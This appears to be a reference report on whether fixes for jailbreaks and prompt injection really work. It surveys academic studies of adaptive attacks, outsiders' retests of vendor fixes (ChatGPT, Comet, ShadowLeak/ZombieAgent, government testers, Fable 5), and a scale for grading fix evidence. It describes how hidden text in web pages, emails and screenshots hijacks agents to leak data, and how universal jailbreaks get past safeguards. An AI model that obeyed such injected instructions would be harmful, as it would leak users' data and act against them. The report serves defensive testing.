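- StruQ, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, failed in every case tested.
- Meta SecAlign, another trained defence, had a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's ready-made attacks and 96% on adapted ones.
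- Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether an input makes a model forget a secret key, had reported almost no missed attacks. Adapted attacks got past it and made the model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

Wang and colleagues and Mukhopadhyay suggest training on the attack prompts they report, but they did not test this. Such training might block those attacks. However, Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones, and they point to the same experience with image classifiers. For those classifiers, training helped only if it generated new attacks as it went along, and only against the types of attack it generated.

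A smaller study from earlier in 2025 reached a similar result. Zhan, Fang and colleagues adapted attacks to eight defences and bypassed all of them, with success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). The same technique may appear in both studies, so their combined results don't show that twenty out of twenty separate defences failed.

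Researchers working on image classifiers had already seen this. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images in 2017. Nasr and colleagues also cite *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020), among the evidence that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think language-model researchers now test defences less well, because many use only old lists of prompts.

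### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded at each challenge. The automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the contestants attempted.

The 100% figure should be read with care because it combines all the contestants' results as if they came from a single attacker. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

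The success rate per submission was also far lower. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. An attacker would need about 9 tries on average without MELON and about 250 with it. If tries were independent, 500 of them at 0.4% each would still have about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87), so MELON could block nearly every attempt in a contest and still fail.

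Other defences did not show this benefit. On four of the six models, the success rate per submission was higher with Spotlighting than without it. That doesn't show Spotlighting made the models weaker, because different people may have attempted the two versions and each comparison covers only one scenario.

### Designs that limit what an agent may do

Some defences may do better because they do not depend on a model recognising an attack. In a "plan-then-execute" design, the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted material. If a user asks the invented email assistant to summarise an inbox, it would plan to read the messages and write a summary. An instruction hidden in an email might distort the summary, but it could not add a step that sends mail, because the plan would already be complete.

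Nasr and colleagues left out designs of this kind, including one called CaMeL, because their attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That is a good reason to expect such designs to hold up, but it is based on how they work rather than on test results. Five of the researchers also co-wrote the CaMeL paper, so an outside test would be especially welcome.

An agent protected this way cannot easily handle a request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", where the right actions depend on what the email contains. Nasr and colleagues note that these designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. For a proper test, they suggest scenarios in which the agent's actions depend partly on untrusted material.

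Less restrictive defences sometimes hold up fairly well too. One example is the warning placed after the retrieved text in Shi and colleagues' passport experiment. But that experiment tested only one model, one scenario and one type of attack, so the same warning might not work elsewhere.

### How far the figures apply to untested suggestions

Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defences to cover a range of techniques rather than at random, so we cannot infer from their results what share of all AI defences would fail. Even a random sample of twelve would leave a good deal of doubt. If 22% of all defences could withstand these attacks, there would still be about a 5% chance of picking twelve that all failed.

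Nasr and colleagues also set out to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A defence that eventually fails may still make attacks harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search typically needed 13 queries to find its first successful attack with no defence, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard, excluding scenarios where it never succeeded. The difference would hardly matter for an automated attack, but it might matter a good deal more to somebody sending emails by hand to a company that investigates suspicious messages. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

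None of the studies in this section measured how often the untested suggestions in attack reports work. Li and Paxson studied patches that developers had already adopted, and most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had passed some test by their authors. Untested suggestions have had less scrutiny, so they might well fail more often. But some are simpler and more drastic than anything Nasr and colleagues tested. For example, removing an email assistant's permission to send mail would probably stop it from forwarding messages, whatever the hidden instruction said.

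A direct study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could collect the recommendations from a year's attack papers, build each one, and test it against the original attack and then against adapted versions. The original researchers could build their own fixes and run the first test with fairly little effort, since they already have the attack and a way to score it.

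## What happened when AI vendors' fixes were retested?

AI vendors rarely publish tests of their fixes, so much of what the public knows comes from outsiders who retried an attack after the vendor changed something. In the best-documented cases from 2023 to 2026, the changes often stopped the reported attack, but testers who kept looking usually found a variant that worked.

Like the Log4j and Exchange cases, these are not a fair sample, and some results never become public. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes bounty rules that forbid participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without permission. Some reports never lead to a fix. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

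### The 2023 ChatGPT extraction

In July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and other researchers found an attack that made OpenAI's ChatGPT output parts of its training data word for word, including some people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 such passages with about $200 worth of queries. They reported the attack to OpenAI on 30 August and published it on 28 November, after a 90-day embargo, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

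In a blog post about the paper, the researchers distinguish between patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability. The exploit was one type of prompt, and the vulnerability was that the model had memorised some of its training data and would sometimes repeat it. OpenAI could block the prompt with a filter or train the model to refuse it, but the memorised text would still be in the model, and another prompt could bring it out.

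ChatGPT soon began rejecting the published type of prompt. In January 2024, security researchers at Dropbox reported that a variant got past this block and recovered training data. OpenAI then blocked the variant too. The first block fixed the exploit, which puts it at level 1 on the evidence scale, but the Dropbox test showed that it did not reach level 2.

### Perplexity's Comet browser

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, with an assistant that can read pages and act for the user. In July 2025, researchers at Brave found that text hidden in a web page could take control of the assistant when a user asked it to summarize the page. In their demonstration, the attack took over the user's Perplexity account. Brave makes a competing browser and was building a similar assistant, so it had relevant expertise but also a commercial interest in the result.

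Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), give a timeline of what followed:

| Date (2025) | What happened | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity | Nothing |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix | Nothing |
| 28 July | Brave retested, found the fix incomplete and sent more details | Nothing |
| 13 August | Brave's "final testing" suggested that the flaw was patched | Nothing |
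| 20 August | Brave published its findings | The flaw "appears to be patched" |
| Later | Brave tested again, found that Perplexity had not fully mitigated this kind of attack, and reported it again | A correction added to the post |

The first retest took one day and found the problem while the flaw was still secret, so nobody outside the two companies relied on the incomplete fix. The second retest's result was wrong, and Brave published a week later.

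Chaikin and Sahib don't say how many attempts Brave made in each test or whether it tried variants, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. The later test may have used a different form of the attack. Chance could also explain the reversal, because language models don't respond the same way every time. An attack that still worked on one try in ten would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

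Brave's wording was suitably cautious, but press coverage left out the caution. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* reported that Brave had confirmed the fix. It also described a "more complete fix" a day after the first one, although Brave's timeline lists only a failed retest on that date. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quoted Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed."

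Brave's correction is undated and sits in the timeline near the end of its post, next to the entry for 20 August. Someone who read the post on the day it came out, or read only the news coverage, would probably have missed it.

The same post also contains unverified mitigations. Chaikin and Sahib list four measures that they think could have prevented such attacks:

- keep the user's instructions separate from the content of web pages;
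- check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for;
- ask the user before any sensitive action, such as sending an email;
- keep browsing by the assistant separate from ordinary browsing, with as few permissions as possible.

The post reports three tests of Perplexity's fix but no test of these four, so they all rate 0 on the evidence scale. The third and fourth may hold up better than the first because, like plan-then-execute designs, they limit what a hijacked assistant can do.

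Brave found another prompt injection flaw in Comet that autumn, this time through text hidden in screenshots. The timeline in Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) lists a report to Perplexity on 1 October and publication on 21 October, with no fix in between. The finding suggests that the underlying vulnerability remained and the assistant could still mistake a page's content for instructions from its user. It doesn't show that the August fix had failed again, because this was a separate flaw.

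### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

The security company Radware found a similar weakness in ChatGPT. In an attack it named ShadowLeak, an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool leak data from the user's Gmail account without the user clicking on anything. Radware found no evidence that attackers had used the attack.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and announced it on 18 September in *ShadowLeak* (2025), stating that OpenAI had confirmed and fixed it. Sources disagree about when OpenAI fixed it. ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) puts the patch in early August, while Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI told Radware it had fixed the flaw on 3 September. Both could be right if OpenAI changed the product in August and confirmed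 the change a month later. The vendor of an online service can change it at any time without giving users a new version to install, so outsiders may be unable to date a fix.

On 26 September, eight days after the announcement, Radware reported a new attack, ZombieAgent. OpenAI had tightened its rules on how ChatGPT may use web links, to stop attackers from sending data out through them. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the new attack bypassed this protection completely. Three days later, Radware submitted an improved version that worked every time, though Radware doesn't give the number of trials. Radware also found ways to make the attack persist between conversations and spread to other people.

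As with the 2023 extraction, OpenAI had blocked one route but left the vulnerability in place. ChatGPT could still take instructions from an email, so Radware only needed another way to get the data out.

Bugcrowd, which handles flaw reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack on 30 September and forwarded the report. Radware asked about its progress in late October, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI responded by limiting which links from emails the agent may open. Bugcrowd's reproduction tested only the attack, and Radware's timeline ends with the fix and does not include a retest.

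The public had the wrong impression twice. Radware knew of a way around the protection from 26 September, but its announcement that OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak stayed up. This would have been hard to avoid because ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent were separate reports, and a warning that the protection had failed might have encouraged attackers to look for the bypass before OpenAI could close it.

The second problem was easier to prevent. Radware's press release announcing ZombieAgent on 8 January (Radware, 2026) described the flaw in the present tense and did not mention that OpenAI had fixed it three weeks earlier. The date of the fix appeared only in the last line of the timeline in Radware's technical post. Radware was developing a product to protect AI agents, and both the press release and the post promoted its services.

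### Government testers in 2025

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), regularly test commercial AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. They are well placed to check fixes because they often see a safeguard before release and get several chances to test it.

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. CAISI found two conventional software flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It got around those protections by combining the flaws with a prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

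OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. That speed is plausible for conventional flaws, which the attack depended on. But OpenAI does not mention a retest by CAISI. It also does not describe what it changed, so readers can't tell whether the prompt injection would still work by itself.

AISI's work with OpenAI involved much more retesting. From May 2025, AISI looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and AISI attacked the new version. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI's responses included:

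- product fixes, some of them for settings that let harmful content pass without triggering any moderation;
- changes to how it enforced its usage policies;
- further training for the classifiers, the models that screen inputs and outputs.

OpenAI also tested its improved monitoring system against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI's testers could read the monitor's reasoning, use prototypes and turn off some protections, and OpenAI did not ban their accounts.

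This is the best evidence from 2025 that retesting confirmed a fix, or at least an improvement. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the full system substantially stronger than before. By the end of the period, AISI still found universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. A real attacker who set off that many flags would probably lose their account before finishing.

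But the published evidence is thin. OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after the changes. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' accounts and adds no results.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its account of similar work with both bodies on the same day. In response to one universal jailbreak that the testers found, Anthropic restructured its safeguards rather than blocking only that exploit. The ChatGPT extraction researchers had called for this kind of repair in 2023. Anthropic did not publish before-and-after figures either.

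One measure of such improvements is the effort an attack takes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though testers still broke every system.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In spring 2026, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI reports in the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

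OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. AISI could not verify that the final version worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. The system card includes no later check by AISI and no OpenAI test result for this jailbreak on the final version. OpenAI may well have tested the fix privately, but on the published evidence it rates 0.

OpenAI disclosed this clearly, which is more than most vendors do, but the next paragraph of the card could mislead readers. There, OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from "these campaigns", which were separate tests by other outside experts. OpenAI adds that later versions of the safeguards resisted previously seen attacks better in those tests, so some of the fixes for GPT-5.5 passed a retest, though OpenAI gives no figures.

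The GPT-5.6 system card, from summer 2026, reports that OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100 chip. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in the family, using CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks.

| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
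| Jailbreak, with blocking turned off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, against the initial safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after additional mitigations | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so the low figures below them are due to the safeguards rather than to reduced ability. The last two rows are a proper retest because OpenAI ran the same attack on the same benchmark before and after the fix. The success rate fell from 10.0% to 0%, which confirms the fix at level 1 for the one attack OpenAI reports.

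AISI's results for the same model show how limited that conclusion is. Over several rounds of testing and improvement with OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards in every round. Finding them often took only hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its abilities. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

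So OpenAI's mitigations could stop a known jailbreak completely without stopping AISI from finding another. AISI again had help that attackers would lack, including the exact wording of the policy and live feedback from the classifiers, so a real attacker might need much longer. But a determined attacker might have more time than AISI did.

Four private organisations tested the safeguards too, starting on 3 June. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all of their findings before launch, but doesn't say whether the testers tried their attacks again.

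### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, while only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

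The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. People disagree about what the finding meant, and most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome.

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The US government imposed export controls over a suspected jailbreak | Anthropic and the press | The controls are confirmed; Anthropic inferred the reason at first, then stated it as fact |
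| The Amazon method got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one | Anthropic, after reviewing the report | Confirmed by the vendor |
| The method gave users dangerous abilities they could not get elsewhere | The government's apparent concern | Disputed by Anthropic |
| Weaker models can do the same things | Anthropic's own tests | No outside test published |
| A new classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases | Anthropic's own figure | No outside figure published |
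| CAISI considers the safeguards extremely strong | Anthropic's account of CAISI's view | Second-hand |

The government's letter on the day of the order gave no details of its concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak, and that a demonstration it had seen found a few minor flaws that were already known. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* names the Department of Commerce as the source of the controls, but takes its description of the evidence from Anthropic.

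On 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It acknowledged the exploit code, which its first statement had not mentioned, and reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same code, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic therefore regards the method as a real but minor bypass, which gave access to routine defensive work that its safeguards block only as a precaution. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling the method an "alleged" jailbreak.

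The Amazon report is separate from a public claim that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny made around the same time. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim too, and found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

Before access returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

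That is a published test of a fix, at level 1. Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials, and the figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic does disclose that, as a side effect, the classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. It doesn't report how much more often, so programmers can't tell from the announcement how disruptive this will be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* included the side effect in its summary, which is good practice.

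Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI had little reason to favour Anthropic, since it is part of the department that had imposed the controls. But its results aren't public, and Anthropic doesn't mention whether CAISI repeated the Amazon method or tried to adapt it to the new classifier. The praise also covers the old safeguards, which the Amazon method had already bypassed, so it isn't evidence that the new classifier works better.

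Anthropic has since promised that when it responds to significant jailbreaks, it will share new safeguards with government partners for independent testing. It also opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, so other researchers can look for variants that the new classifier misses.

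## What counts as testing a fix for a jailbreak or prompt injection?

To test a fix, somebody has to measure how often the attack succeeds with the fix and without it, on a system that is otherwise the same. Tests that meet this minimum still vary a great deal in strength. A full test has six steps:

1. Write down the threat model (what the attacker can do and what counts as success) and the exact version of the system.
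2. Measure the attack success rate without the fix and with it.
3. Try variants of the attack that nobody used to design the fix.
4. Have somebody who knows the fix try to defeat it, and record how much effort they spent.
5. Measure how much the fix interferes with ordinary use.
6. Repeat the main tests on the deployed system.

The early steps take little effort, and if a fix fails one, there is usually no need to run the later ones. If the reported attack still works, there is little point in hiring experts to look for a cleverer one.

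### Evidence levels

Steps 2 to 4 correspond to the levels of the evidence scale. The scale is this reference's own and not an industry standard.

| Level | What testing has shown | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because nobody has reported a test | Whether the fix works at all |
| 1 | The fix blocks the reported attack | Whether it blocks rewordings and other routes |
| 2 | The fix blocks variants that its designers had not seen | Whether it stops an attacker who studies it |
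| 3 | The fix withstands adaptive attack up to a stated effort | Whether it stops a more skilled or persistent attacker |

Any level above 0 needs the number of trials and successful attacks beside it, since "blocks" could describe 0 successful attacks in 20 trials or 0 in 2,000. Level 0 means only that nobody has tested the fix, so if a fix fails its first test, the report should list it as failed rather than return it to level 0.

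A report should also state who ran the test and on which system. The level doesn't show either, because a vendor can run a weak test on the real product and an outside team can run a strong one on a prototype. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new Fable 5 classifier is level 1 evidence from the vendor. The same figure from CAISI would still be level 1, but readers would have more reason to believe it.

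### The threat model and the version

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a threat model for jailbreaks into three parts: the criteria for success, the range of harmful goals the attacker might have, and the conditions the attacker works under. For the invented email assistant, success could mean that a private message reaches an outside address. The goal is to steal mail, and the attacker can email the user but cannot see the system prompt or change any settings.

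The choice of goal can greatly change the result. Davies describes a model that took AISI's testers about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Saying that this model was tested "against jailbreaks" would be nearly useless without naming the category.

Standard benchmarks have threat models too, and some are narrow. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives each system a harmful prompt in its original form and in altered forms, and compares the responses. Each test consists of one prompt and one response, and the benchmark does not cover attacks that adapt over several turns. This limit is reasonable for a benchmark that has to treat many products alike, but a good score does not show that a vendor's fix survives an attacker who adapts after a failed first attempt.

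Recording the version is harder for AI products than for ordinary software. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that companies update many hosted models silently, so outsiders may not know which version they are testing. If the finder measured the attack in March and the fix in May, the model might have changed in between. The simplest protection is for finders to rerun the attack without the fix on the day they test the fix, and to record the date, the model's identifier and its settings.

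### Before and after

*PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI agents may do, describes a careful way to make the comparison, in which both runs use the same cases, target version and text-generation settings. Because a crash could otherwise look like a successful defence, the researchers count technical failures such as timeouts separately, and remove a result from the main table if more than 5% of its runs failed this way.

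The finder in the email example cannot edit the company's system prompt, so they test the warning line on a copy of the assistant, built with the same model and a mailbox of invented messages. They first check that the hidden instruction still works about 40% of the time on the copy. With the warning line added, the attack succeeds in 0 of 20 trials. If the line had no effect, the attack would fail all 20 trials only about once in 27,000 such tests (0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.00004). The line therefore almost certainly makes the attack less successful on this copy, and the fix reaches level 1.

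Measurements before and after a fix must count attempts in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that compared two jailbreak methods and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method was counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, while the second got only one response per request. The same mistake could make a useless fix look effective. With the attack on the email assistant that works in 40% of tries, a finder who allowed five tries before the fix and one after it would report a drop from about 92% to 40%.

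They must also score success equally well. Many researchers use a language model as a judge to decide whether an attack worked, and judges make mistakes. If an attack's true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge detects) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. If these were the same product before and after a fix, the fix would appear to lower the rate by 14 percentage points even though the true rate had not changed. This could plausibly happen if the fix changed the style of the model's answers.

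In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), the uncertainty added by an automatic judge depended mainly on the type of attack and much less on the model under test. A worse problem arises when the fix is a filter that resembles the judge. Rando and colleagues note that such a filter can get a nearly perfect score because it blocks exactly what the judge would have counted as harmful, while both miss the same harmful answers.

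Prompt injection is often easier to score than a jailbreak because the attacker wants a visible action. If the injection tells an assistant to forward a message, for example, the finder can check whether that message is in the outbox. For jailbreaks, the finder could read a sample of responses from before and after the fix, ideally without knowing which are which.

### What zero successes can show

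Zero successes in 20 trials does not mean that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
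| 299 | just under 1% |

For more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Other methods give slightly different bounds, so a report should name the one it uses. The two-sided Wilson interval, which is common in AI security papers, has an upper limit of 16.1% for 0 in 20.

The finder's result is therefore compatible with an attack that still works up to about 14% of the time. Even a much lower rate could matter, because an attacker can send many emails for free. If each email had a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent emails succeeds would be about 78% (1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78).

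The trials also have to be independent. Some models can be set to give nearly the same answer to the same input every time, and at that setting the finder would learn little more from 20 repeats than from one. The finder should use the settings that real users have and vary the harmless parts of the test, such as the other messages in the inbox.

### Variants the fix has not seen

The finder next writes 100 reworded versions of the hidden instruction and tries each once with the warning line in place. Eleven succeed (11%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 19%), so the fix does not reach level 2.

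These results don't show that the line stops the original email or that it is weaker against rewordings. If the original email also still worked 11% of the time, it would fail 20 times in a row about 10% of the time (0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10). To measure how much the line helps against rewordings, the finder would need to run those without the line too.

The 11% could also mean either that every rewording works about one time in nine, or that eleven of them work nearly every time and the rest never do. The second is worse because an attacker who found one of the eleven could reuse it on every customer. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends running each attack several times to find its success rate. Repeats use up trials that could have gone to new attacks, so one compromise is to try many variants once and repeat only the ones that work.

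A variant counts as unseen only if the people who built the fix did not use it. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared filters for Anthropic's models, they used about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, and only from people whose exchanges had never gone into the filters' training data. This is stricter than holding back some messages from each person, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. (They did choose how to weight combined filters using the same test data, which could flatter those results slightly, although equal weights did almost as well.)

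For jailbreaks, testers can assemble variants from known techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks from papers, code repositories and online forums, which could form more than 100 million combinations. They adapted each technique instead of copying published prompts because they expected vendors to have blocked the exact wording but not the underlying method. Levels 1 and 2 differ in the same way, by whether a fix is tested against the exact wording or against variants that use the same method.

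Tests on four leading models in July 2026 covered 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. In these tests, a jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of serious misuse.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
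| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

These costs are for a tester who already has the toolkit, but they suggest that testing a fix against variants need not be expensive, at least when the fix is weak. A good result would be evidence for level 2 only, because Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that change in response to the target. A varied test set also matters. *PIArena* (2026), a comparison of prompt injection defences, found that defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others.

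### Attackers who adapt

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by learning from failure. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an AI system does a job such as reviewing code or drafting support replies. An attacking model has up to 15 rounds and sees each response before trying again, while the defender remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Three models took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests. The table gives the share of contests in which the attacker had succeeded by each round.

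| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after the first round would have found almost nothing. The rates were still rising at round 15, a limit that Jain and colleagues chose to save computing costs. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds.)

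Some of this rise comes from having more tries. Across all three defenders, the attacker succeeded in 3 of 945 first rounds. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent tries would succeed about 5% of the time, compared with the 11.4% that Jain and colleagues observed. But 3 successes are too few to estimate the first-round rate precisely, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the attacker learned.

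In a separate experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers the record of their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, and withheld it from others. Both groups had 15 attempts per contest. Attackers with the record won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without it won none.

The bound in the previous table does not cover an adaptive attacker. Attackers without the record won 0 of 36 contests, which gives an upper limit of 9.6% (by the Wilson method) for attackers who choose their attempts in the same way. But attackers with the record won 36% of contests against the same defenders with the same number of attempts. The formula estimates how often attacks like the tested ones succeed. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to move towards attacks the tester never tried, which may have a different success rate.

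More trials don't solve this problem. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models, adapting as it went. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A defence that used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. The formula would give a bound of 0.02% for this result, but the bound would apply only to that attacker. The result is impressive evidence at level 3, and a report should describe it as no leaks in 15,000 attempts by a particular automated attacker.

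Rando and colleagues explain that earlier research on image classifiers often limited how much an attacker could change each pixel, so testers knew what space to search. With language models, any text could be an attack, and nobody has a good way to search all possible text for the worst case.

Testers can't bound the success of every attacker, so the best substitute is to report how hard someone tried to break the fix. Useful details are hours of work, number of attempts, the attackers' skill and what they knew about the fix. Hours alone can mislead, because an hour with an automated tool is worth far more than an hour of typing prompts by hand. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI testers using a custom algorithm to send a system thousands of prompts.

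Fixes that enforce rules outside the model are also worth testing adaptively. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) says that several such defences have reportedly nearly eliminated attacks on AgentDojo, but that benchmark's ready-made attacks also made weaker defences look better than they were. An attacker who knows the rules might find a harmful action that they permit.

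### A one-paragraph fix under repeated attack

Jain and colleagues also tested a fix much like the finder's warning line. They added a paragraph to the defender's prompt that told the defender to trust the main part of a task over later additions that contradict it. An attacker model faced defenders with and without the paragraph, in 270 contests each. The attacker's overall success rate was 40.7% without the paragraph and 25.9% with it, but the benefit varied greatly by scenario.

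| What the attacker wanted | Attacker wins without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of a rejected academic paper | 13 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| A free item from a game merchant | 10 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| A better security score for a vendor | 6 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| A forbidden account number in meeting notes | 30 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
| Approval of vulnerable code | 33 of 45 | 28 of 45 |
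| Another user's password | 18 of 45 | 18 of 45 |

The paragraph worked well when the attacker pretended to have authority, but it didn't work at all when the attacker wanted the password. The changes in the third, fourth and fifth rows could be due to chance. A single overall figure would hide all of this, so a report should give an evidence level for each kind of attack rather than one for the whole fix.

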